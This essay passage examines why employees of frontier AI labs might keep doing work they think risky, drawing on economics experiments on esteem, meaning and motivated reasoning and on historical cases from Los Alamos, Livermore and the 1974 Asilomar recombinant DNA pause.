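Experiments on status and meaning mostly leave out harm. In *Status as a Valued Resource* (2004), Huberman, Loch and Önçüler had people compete for public recognition that had no cash value, and participants gave up some money for it. This suggests that people want esteem for its own sake and not only because it leads to better jobs. The result partly supports the status explanation for lab employees, but that explanation also requires that people accept a danger to others in exchange for esteem, which the game didn't test. An experiment that offered people recognition, and no money, for letting a mouse be killed would come closer to testing it.

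Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec (2008) studied meaning in work by paying people to build Lego figures, with a little less for each new one, until they chose to stop. The experimenters kept some participants' finished figures. For other participants, they took each figure apart in front of the person while he or she built the next. Both groups had the same pay scale, but people who saw their figures taken apart stopped sooner.

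Nobody needed the Lego figures in either case, so the difference cannot have come from doing good. People apparently work harder when what they make continues to exist. A model that millions of people use offers plenty of this kind of meaning, whether or not it is good for the world. Lab employees might therefore keep some of the satisfaction they describe even if they concluded that their work did harm.

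Burbano (2016) advertised short jobs on online marketplaces and told some workers about the employer's social responsibility. Those workers asked for less pay than the others for the same job. Schneider and colleagues also cite an experiment by Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019) in which a firm that advertised its work as socially oriented attracted substantially more applicants.

A lab with a convincing safety mission can therefore expect more applicants and lower pay demands than an equally good lab without one. If the company in the example of the five programmers persuaded the one who wanted an extra $150,000 that joining would make the world safer, she might work there for $100,000 or less. This gives labs a financial reason to talk about safety, in addition to any sincere one. The workers in Burbano's study responded to what the employer told them, as would applicants who can't check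 a lab's claims until they work there.

### Beliefs that pay

Participants' choices might also have shaped their beliefs. Falk and colleagues asked about *p* right after participants had decided. Those who had just taken €10 had a reason to tell themselves that the mice would have died anyway, so the link between low estimates and taking the money could partly reflect excuses made afterward.

To check for this in the charity version, Falk and colleagues asked 87 outsiders who had no decision to make for the same estimate, and paid them if they came close. The participants' average was slightly higher than the outsiders', but not significantly so, whereas an excuse would have required lower estimates. That is good evidence against a general bias. It doesn't rule out that people who kept the money lowered their estimates while people who gave it up raised theirs, because the two distortions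 would cancel out in the average.

Other experiments have found such a bias when people learn about the reward first. In *Bribing the Self* (2020), Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues had advisers recommend one of two options to another person and offered them a bonus for recommending a particular one. Advisers who learned of the bonus before comparing the options were more likely to recommend the one that paid them than advisers who learned of it afterwards. Both groups could have lied for the bonus, so the difference suggests that those who knew about it from the start had at least partly convinced themselves that the option was good.

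Motivated reasoning is real, but it doesn't always occur when money is involved. In *On Self-Serving Strategic Beliefs* (2020), Ging-Jehli, Schneider and Weber let participants take money from an opponent to stop the opponent from doing harm later. This gave participants a reason to think badly of the opponent, yet their beliefs did not differ from those of neutral observers. Motivated reasoning is probably strongest when the evidence is vague enough to support several conclusions.

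Evidence about how likely AI is to cause human extinction is unusually vague, and lab employees usually learn what a lab pays before they have to judge its safety plans. The order of events in *Bribing the Self* suggests a test. Researchers could ask doctoral students for their p(doom) and their opinion of each lab before any of them had a job offer, then ask again after some had joined a lab. If those who joined became more optimistic about their own lab than classmates who had turned down similar offers, that would point to motivated reasoning, although inside knowledge of the lab could also explain the difference.

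### From ten euros to a career

These experiments differ from work at a frontier lab most in their stakes. Someone who would kill a mouse for €10 might refuse to kill a person for the same amount, while an offer of $10 million might persuade people who had refused €10. Falk and Szech offered some participants up to €50, and 27.1% still would not kill their mouse, according to a passage reproduced on the web page *Markets Tempt*. How many of them would have refused a lab's pay is unknown, and offering that much in an experiment would be too expensive.

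The harm in the experiments was also more certain. Participants who took the money knew that a mouse would die within days or that a particular surgery would not happen, while an engineer at an AI company knows only that her work might contribute to a future catastrophe. Uncertainty makes it easier to believe whatever is convenient, so the experiments probably understate the role of motivated reasoning at AI companies. But they may overstate how callous people are, because only the person who took the money benefited from a mouse's death, whereas an engineer can point to diseases that her models may help cure.

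The participants in the mouse experiment were also in no danger themselves. The catastrophe that employees at AI labs fear would kill them and their children too, which ought to make them more careful than people who endanger only strangers. This gives a selfish employee little extra reason for care, since her own work barely changes her own risk, but it could greatly affect how she feels about the work.

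Finally, the members of the mouse groups each chose once, privately and at the same time. They couldn't agree beforehand to refuse the money, and they never learned who had taken it. Employees at AI companies have years to think about their work, and they can talk to the colleagues whose choices determine whether their own refusal would matter.

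## Bomb scientists and biologists who faced the same choice

The experiments above used small sums of money and laboratory mice. Physicists and biologists have faced a similar choice with their careers at stake and, some of them believed, a great many lives. These cases were not controlled experiments, but in each one, either a reward that frontier labs offer was missing or a reason for the work disappeared while people were still doing it.

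| | Bomb scientists, 1945 | Weapons designers, 1980s | Gene researchers, 1974 | Frontier labs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could employees get rich? | No | No | Very few | Many |
| Could they publish? | No | Seldom | Yes | Seldom |
| Main competitor | Germany, until late 1944 | Soviet Union | Other universities | Other labs, China |
| Who could stop the work? | US government | US government | Scientists and funders | Companies and governments |

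### Los Alamos without a German bomb

The United States designed the first atomic bombs at a secret Manhattan Project laboratory in Los Alamos, New Mexico. The laboratory paid academics roughly what their universities had paid them, and nobody could publish, so money and public fame explain little of why physicists worked there. The esteem of colleagues could explain more, since many of the world's best physicists lived there together. Robert Wilson, who headed the research division, recalls in the Nuclear Museum's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview* that he felt "about a foot taller" when he was with the director, Robert Oppenheimer.

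Many of the bomb scientists had joined because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. In *Los Alamos From Below*, Feynman says he first refused to take part and went back to his thesis, but after about three minutes he began pacing the floor and thinking about the Germans. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came with the British team, says in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat* that he wanted a bomb only to deter Hitler from using one.

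This resembles the argument that a careful AI lab has to stay ahead of a careless one. In late 1944, however, American investigators who entered Strasbourg found evidence that Germany had no large-scale bomb project. Rotblat heard the news, asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Oppenheimer later estimated that there were perhaps 1,000 or more scientists at Los Alamos. According to OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat*, a history from the US Department of Energy, Rotblat was the only one who left for moral reasons.

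*Rotblat Account*, an extract from Rotblat's 1985 essay "Leaving the Bomb Project", lists the reasons other scientists gave for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether their calculations were right, and these scientists thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others hoped to save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Still others agreed that the project should have stopped when the German threat disappeared, but feared for their careers if they said so. Rotblat considered all these people a minority with a social conscience, and thought most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

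His account relies on his own memory after forty years, and he had a reason to think well of his choice. He also could not question his colleagues about it once he had announced that he was leaving. But he did not claim to be a better person, and wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave differently if a similar situation arose.

Feynman stayed on the bomb project after Germany's defeat. In the 1981 BBC interview *The Pleasure of Finding Things Out*, he said that the defeat had removed his reason for working on the bomb, but that it had not occurred to him to reconsider. "I simply didn't think, okay?" he said, and he called this immoral. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists and also stayed, testified in 1954 that he and his colleagues began thinking about the moral implications only when the bomb fell on Japan. Cornell University Press uses this remark as a heading in its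 edition of the testimony.

These admissions fit the job satisfaction explanation better than the replaceability excuse, because a physicist would have had to think about leaving before deciding that it would make no difference.

However, Germany's defeat tested the scientists less severely than it seems. Most of them had not seen the intelligence from Strasbourg, and Wilson says they understood how little Germany had achieved only at the end of the war. Germany surrendered on May 8, 1945, about ten weeks before the first bomb test on July 16. A physicist who reconsidered on the day of the surrender had only those weeks left until the test, and the war with Japan gave him a serious reason to finish. AI researchers have no such final test, because another model follows each release, so someone who stays at a frontier lab only until the next result could stay for an entire career.

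Work on the bomb also sped up after Germany surrendered. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) reprints testimony in which Oppenheimer said he did not think they had ever worked harder than in the months between Germany's defeat and the use of the bomb. He had suggested design changes that would have used the scarce nuclear material more efficiently, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, refused because he considered any delay unacceptable. Haste made sense for people who thought the bomb would save lives by shortening the war. But Oppenheimer added that they wanted to have the job done before the war was over, which could also mean they were afraid of finishing too late for their work to matter.

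Groves saw reasons to build the bomb even without the German threat. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, quotes his record of a March 1945 conversation with the undersecretary of war. They agreed that defeating Germany would remove "the race element" but not the need to go ahead. Groves also remarked that if anyone flinched from using the bomb, it would make a mess of the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work. The people in charge of a project can evidently still have reasons to continue, some of them personal, after the race that justified it is over.

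### Robert Wilson's meeting

Some scientists at Los Alamos did ask why they were continuing. Wilson had been a pacifist before the war. Sometime between January and April 1945, he put up notices for a meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget", the gadget being the bomb. Oppenheimer warned him that the meeting would get him into trouble with the security officers. Wilson held it anyway, and perhaps twenty people came to discuss why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won.

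Oppenheimer came too and dominated the discussion. He pointed out that delegates would soon meet in San Francisco to organise the United Nations. If nobody had demonstrated the bomb by then, they would plan the peace without knowing about the most important weapon in the world. The scientists also suspected that the military would keep an untested bomb secret after the war. They agreed that they should build and demonstrate the bomb so that the nations could make a genuine peace. In 1982, Wilson called this a "rationalization".

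The argument was reasonable, but it depended on testing the bomb before the conference ended. The conference opened on April 25, and the delegates signed the United Nations Charter on June 26, almost three weeks before the first test. The reason that had replaced the German threat had now largely failed too, but the work continued. The scientists could have fallen back on a weaker version of it, because the Charter did not come into force until October. Even so, people who stay for a particular reason should at least hesitate when it fails, and there is little sign that the scientists did.

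In the documentary *The Day After Trinity* (1981), Wilson said he could not understand why he had not left after Germany's defeat. The idea had not been in the air, he said, and he did not know of anyone who had done it. Rotblat had, but security officers had threatened to arrest him if he told his colleagues why, The New York Review of Books reported after his death. He agreed to say that he wanted to be closer to his family. So when Wilson's group debated whether to go on, they did not know that a colleague had just quit over the same question.

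OpenAI's old exit agreements could have had a similar effect on its staff. But silence can explain only part of why people stay. Everyone at the frontier labs could read Jacob Coxon's reasons for leaving Anthropic. Several researchers then spoke up, but most kept their jobs.

### The scientists who had time to think

The project's laboratory in Chicago is a useful comparison because people there worked under the same government, in the same war, with similar secrecy. Byers explains that they had largely solved their main technical problems by 1944, so the pace was less intense. They began to discuss what nuclear energy would do to the world after the war. The Army ordered the younger scientists to meet only in twos and threes, but they organised seminars anyway.

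The best-known result was the Franck Report of June 11, 1945, by James Franck, Leo Szilard and five colleagues. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would lose the United States public support around the world, start an arms race, and spoil the chances of an agreement to control such weapons. They wanted the government to show the bomb to the world in an uninhabited place first. Arthur Compton, who directed the laboratory, forwarded the report with a memo suggesting that it did not need much attention. Four days later, a panel of four scientists, including Compton and Oppenheimer, advised that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

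Oppenheimer testified that the debate about using the bomb was liveliest in Chicago and that he had heard very little of it at Los Alamos. This supports the idea that absorbing work crowds out doubts, but the two laboratories differed in other ways too. Szilard, who worked in Chicago, would probably have raised objections anywhere. Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, was charming and steered such conversations back to practical problems.

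Franck's group also addressed only how the government should use the bomb. They did not threaten to stop work, and by June 1945 such a threat would have had little effect because the project hardly needed them any more. Finishing their work had given them time to object but had taken away most of their leverage. The same could happen to engineers at frontier labs as AI models take over their programming.

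Los Alamos shows that brilliant people will build a terrible weapon without being paid a fortune. But AI researchers might not do the same, because the war put other pressures on the people at Los Alamos. Many technicians there were soldiers and could not resign, and a young civilian who left risked being drafted. When Rotblat asked to leave, the intelligence chief produced a thick file of accusations that he planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. The group also excluded scientists who had refused to join. The physicist Lise Meitner, whose work had helped to explain nuclear fission, turned down an invitation to join the British team because she wanted nothing to do with a bomb.

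For a while after the war, Feynman felt the danger of the bomb as well as believing in it. He was sure that somebody would use it again soon. When he saw people building a bridge, he thought they were foolish to make anything, because it would all be destroyed. He wondered whether his mood came from the recent death of his wife, and he was wrong that the bomb would be used again soon. But his reaction shows how taking such a forecast seriously can affect a person's daily life. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that many people at AI companies do not take such forecasts seriously in this way.

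### What Oppenheimer meant by "technically sweet"

The Oppenheimer phrase that Geoffrey Hinton used to paraphrase when people asked about his own work was about the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer said it at the 1954 hearing on whether he could be trusted with government secrets. In October 1949, he had chaired a committee of scientists who advised against developing this much more powerful weapon. He had also signed a statement that such a bomb "should never be produced", as a lawyer reminded him in an exchange printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*. President Truman ordered the work to go ahead, and Oppenheimer stopped opposing it after Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a design in early 1951 that was likely to work.

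He explained the change by saying that "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it", and that people argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded. He said the same had been true of the atomic bomb. Three days later, he told the hearing that the 1949 programme was so tortured that one could argue against having the weapon at all, but that the 1951 programme was too sweet to argue with.

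If an elegant design can end a moral objection, the objection was probably never wholly moral. The phrase is therefore good evidence that interesting work attracts scientists, and it matches what Rotblat's colleagues said about waiting for the test. But the new design also changed the strategic argument. Once Americans knew that a hydrogen bomb would work, they had more reason to fear that Soviet physicists would find the same method. Oppenheimer's words are also less of a pure confession than people usually assume, because he was defending himself against the suspicion that disloyalty lay behind his earlier opposition. Saying that he had opposed a bad design and accepted a good one made him look like an honest technical adviser.

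This case resembles AI companies more closely than Los Alamos does in one way, because the country was no longer fighting for its survival and Oppenheimer could say no. But he was an adviser to the government, which made the decision and owned the result. A researcher who finds an elegant training method at a frontier lab usually has shares that would rise if it worked, and Oppenheimer had no such stake in the "sweet" design.

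### How Livermore's designers came to feel at ease

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson studied people who chose to design nuclear weapons as an ordinary peacetime career. They worked at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which designed the neutron bomb and the warhead of the MX missile. Gusterson had been an anti-nuclear activist, and became curious after he debated a Livermore scientist and liked him, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997). He spent two and a half years on the research. His book, *Nuclear Rites* (1996), ends with comments by nine of the people he wrote about, according to Danny Reviews' *Nuclear Rites* (1998). Some of them could therefore dispute his account in print.

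Gusterson found that many weapons scientists were deeply convinced that their work was right, according to the University of California Press. Three quarters of them were active Christians, MIT News reports, and an unexpected number were liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War. They saw themselves as preventing nuclear war, reasoning that a country with reliable weapons would never have to use them. Critics of the laboratories had explained the scientists' choice differently. Gusterson quotes one of them, Donald King, an administrator who quit a laboratory and joined the anti-nuclear movement. King thought most employees took their jobs because they needed work and the pay was good, and that most had never given much thought to whether the work was moral.

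Gusterson thinks that life at the laboratory did much to create this conviction. In a passage reproduced by the Los Alamos Study Group (LASG), which campaigns for disarmament, he writes that becoming a weapons scientist changes people's fears, joys and excitements as well as their beliefs. The change began with the investigation for a security clearance. According to his account in LASG's *Working with Secrets*, the daily practice of secrecy then set the scientists apart as a privileged and rather isolated elite, made them loyal to the group, and taught them to watch themselves. They also could not discuss their work with outsiders, so only colleagues who did the same work could fully judge it.

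Nuclear tests completed a weapons designer's training. A designer spent months or years on a device and then watched it succeed or fail under the Nevada desert. Gusterson describes these tests as rituals of initiation that gave designers standing among their colleagues and a feeling of mastery over the weapon. An explosion that alarmed protesters could reassure its designer. Releasing an AI model could have a similar effect on its makers, because each release without a catastrophe makes the next one feel more ordinary. But people can't infer much about whether a government will start a nuclear war from a successful test, or about a superintelligence from a harmless chatbot.

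Fieldwork like Gusterson's cannot easily separate how a workplace changes people from who chooses to work there. People who were never persuaded by the argument for deterrence would have been unlikely to apply, or might have left before he could interview them. Even so, he gives a believable account of how a person can sincerely believe in dangerous work without first calculating that it does more good than harm. One reason not to apply this account too directly to AI is that experience seems to have made people at Livermore calmer, while Samuel Marks has remarked that senior staff at Anthropic worry more than junior staff.

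After the Cold War, the United States stopped nuclear test explosions, and Gusterson (2005) writes that many veteran weapons designers chose to retire. Those who stayed used computer simulations to maintain old weapons, and some of the scientific challenges became tiny. The designers still had their salaries and could still believe in deterrence, so the retirements suggest that the work itself had kept them in the job. But many were old enough to retire anyway, and the Soviet Union had collapsed, which could also explain why they left.

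Leaving weapons work early was harder. In extracts from Debra Rosenthal's 1990 book on two other weapons laboratories, also in LASG's collection, scientists said they could not list classified projects on a public résumé and gradually became less visible to other researchers. One said that the longer a person stayed, the harder it was to leave. A few years at a frontier lab usually improve a person's job prospects, so AI employees have a weaker case for saying they are stuck. But they do have shares to lose, which the weapons designers at a government laboratory never had.

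### The biologists who stopped

In 1974, molecular biologists asked each other to stop some of their most exciting experiments, and as far as anyone knows, everyone complied. They had recently learned to join DNA from different organisms, making recombinant DNA, and to put it into bacteria that would copy it. The usual bacterium was *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Paul Berg of Stanford had planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned him in 1971 to object that the bacteria might escape and spread the virus's genes to people. Berg eventually postponed the experiment.

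By 1973 the technique had become much easier, and more biologists were worried. In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that multiplies in bacteria. They acknowledged that the danger was potential rather than demonstrated. The signers included several people best placed to do the experiments, among them Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the easier method.

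About 150 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, and agreed to end the pause for most experiments and to match precautions to the estimated risk. Riskier work would need better-sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. They still ruled out a few experiments, such as those with genes from the most dangerous microbes. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research in the United States, turned these ideas into official guidelines in 1976.

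The pause is good evidence that competition for credit does not force scientists to carry on. These biologists were in a priority race, and several of them later won Nobel Prizes. But because everyone stopped, nobody lost their place. Cheating would have brought little reward, since a biologist who secretly did a forbidden experiment would have had to publish it to get credit, revealing the violation. A frontier lab that cheats on a pause, however, can make money from the better model without explaining how it was trained.

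Other conditions helped. The field was small enough that its leaders knew each other, and their work depended on public grants, so a funder could punish anyone who ignored the rules. Cohen had developed one of the most useful tools, a small ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria. He asked laboratories that wanted it to promise not to use it for certain dangerous experiments. The scientists also knew that a conference would review the pause within months. It lasted about seven months, and they had plenty of other experiments to do in the meantime. Even a curious scientist could wait that long, and nobody had to decide whether to abandon the problem for good, as some people want AI researchers to do with superintelligence.

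The biologists also faced some of the risk themselves. An escaped microbe would probably have infected laboratory workers first, and on the last evening at Asilomar lawyers warned the scientists that injured people could sue them. Like OpenAI's training pauses of 2026, the biologists' pause is therefore weaker evidence that people will stop because of a danger they share with everybody on Earth.

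### What Asilomar left out

Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that the scientists were making public policy in private. Sheldon Krimsky's *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) and Susan Wright's *Molecular Politics* (1994) develop this criticism. The organisers had narrowed the discussion to laboratory accidents. They set aside biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings, and they gave hardly any say to the technicians and neighbours who would share the risk. On this view, the scientists gave up a few months of research partly to keep outsiders from regulating them. That motive would make the pause less noble, but it would still give an industry a reason to pause.

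Other critics thought the biologists had worried too much. James Watson, who had signed the letter, argued at Asilomar for ending the pause and later regretted his part in it. Recombinant DNA caused no epidemic, and the government relaxed its rules within a few years. The scientists could not have known this in 1974, however, and learning more was well worth a seven-month delay.

Business interests existed but were small. In November 1974, during the pause, Stanford and the University of California applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method, which eventually earned them more than $200 million. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976, and several groups were soon racing to make human insulin in bacteria. In 1977, researchers at the University of California in San Francisco admitted they had cloned a rat insulin gene with a DNA carrier that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified.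 They said they had destroyed the results and started again with an approved carrier. The breach was minor and may have come from confusion about the rules, but it happened in the field where competition for credit and money was strongest.

Berg doubted that scientists could repeat Asilomar for newer disputes. He wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that most scientists working on recombinant DNA in the 1970s were at public institutions and could speak freely, whereas many of their successors worked for companies, where commercial considerations came first.
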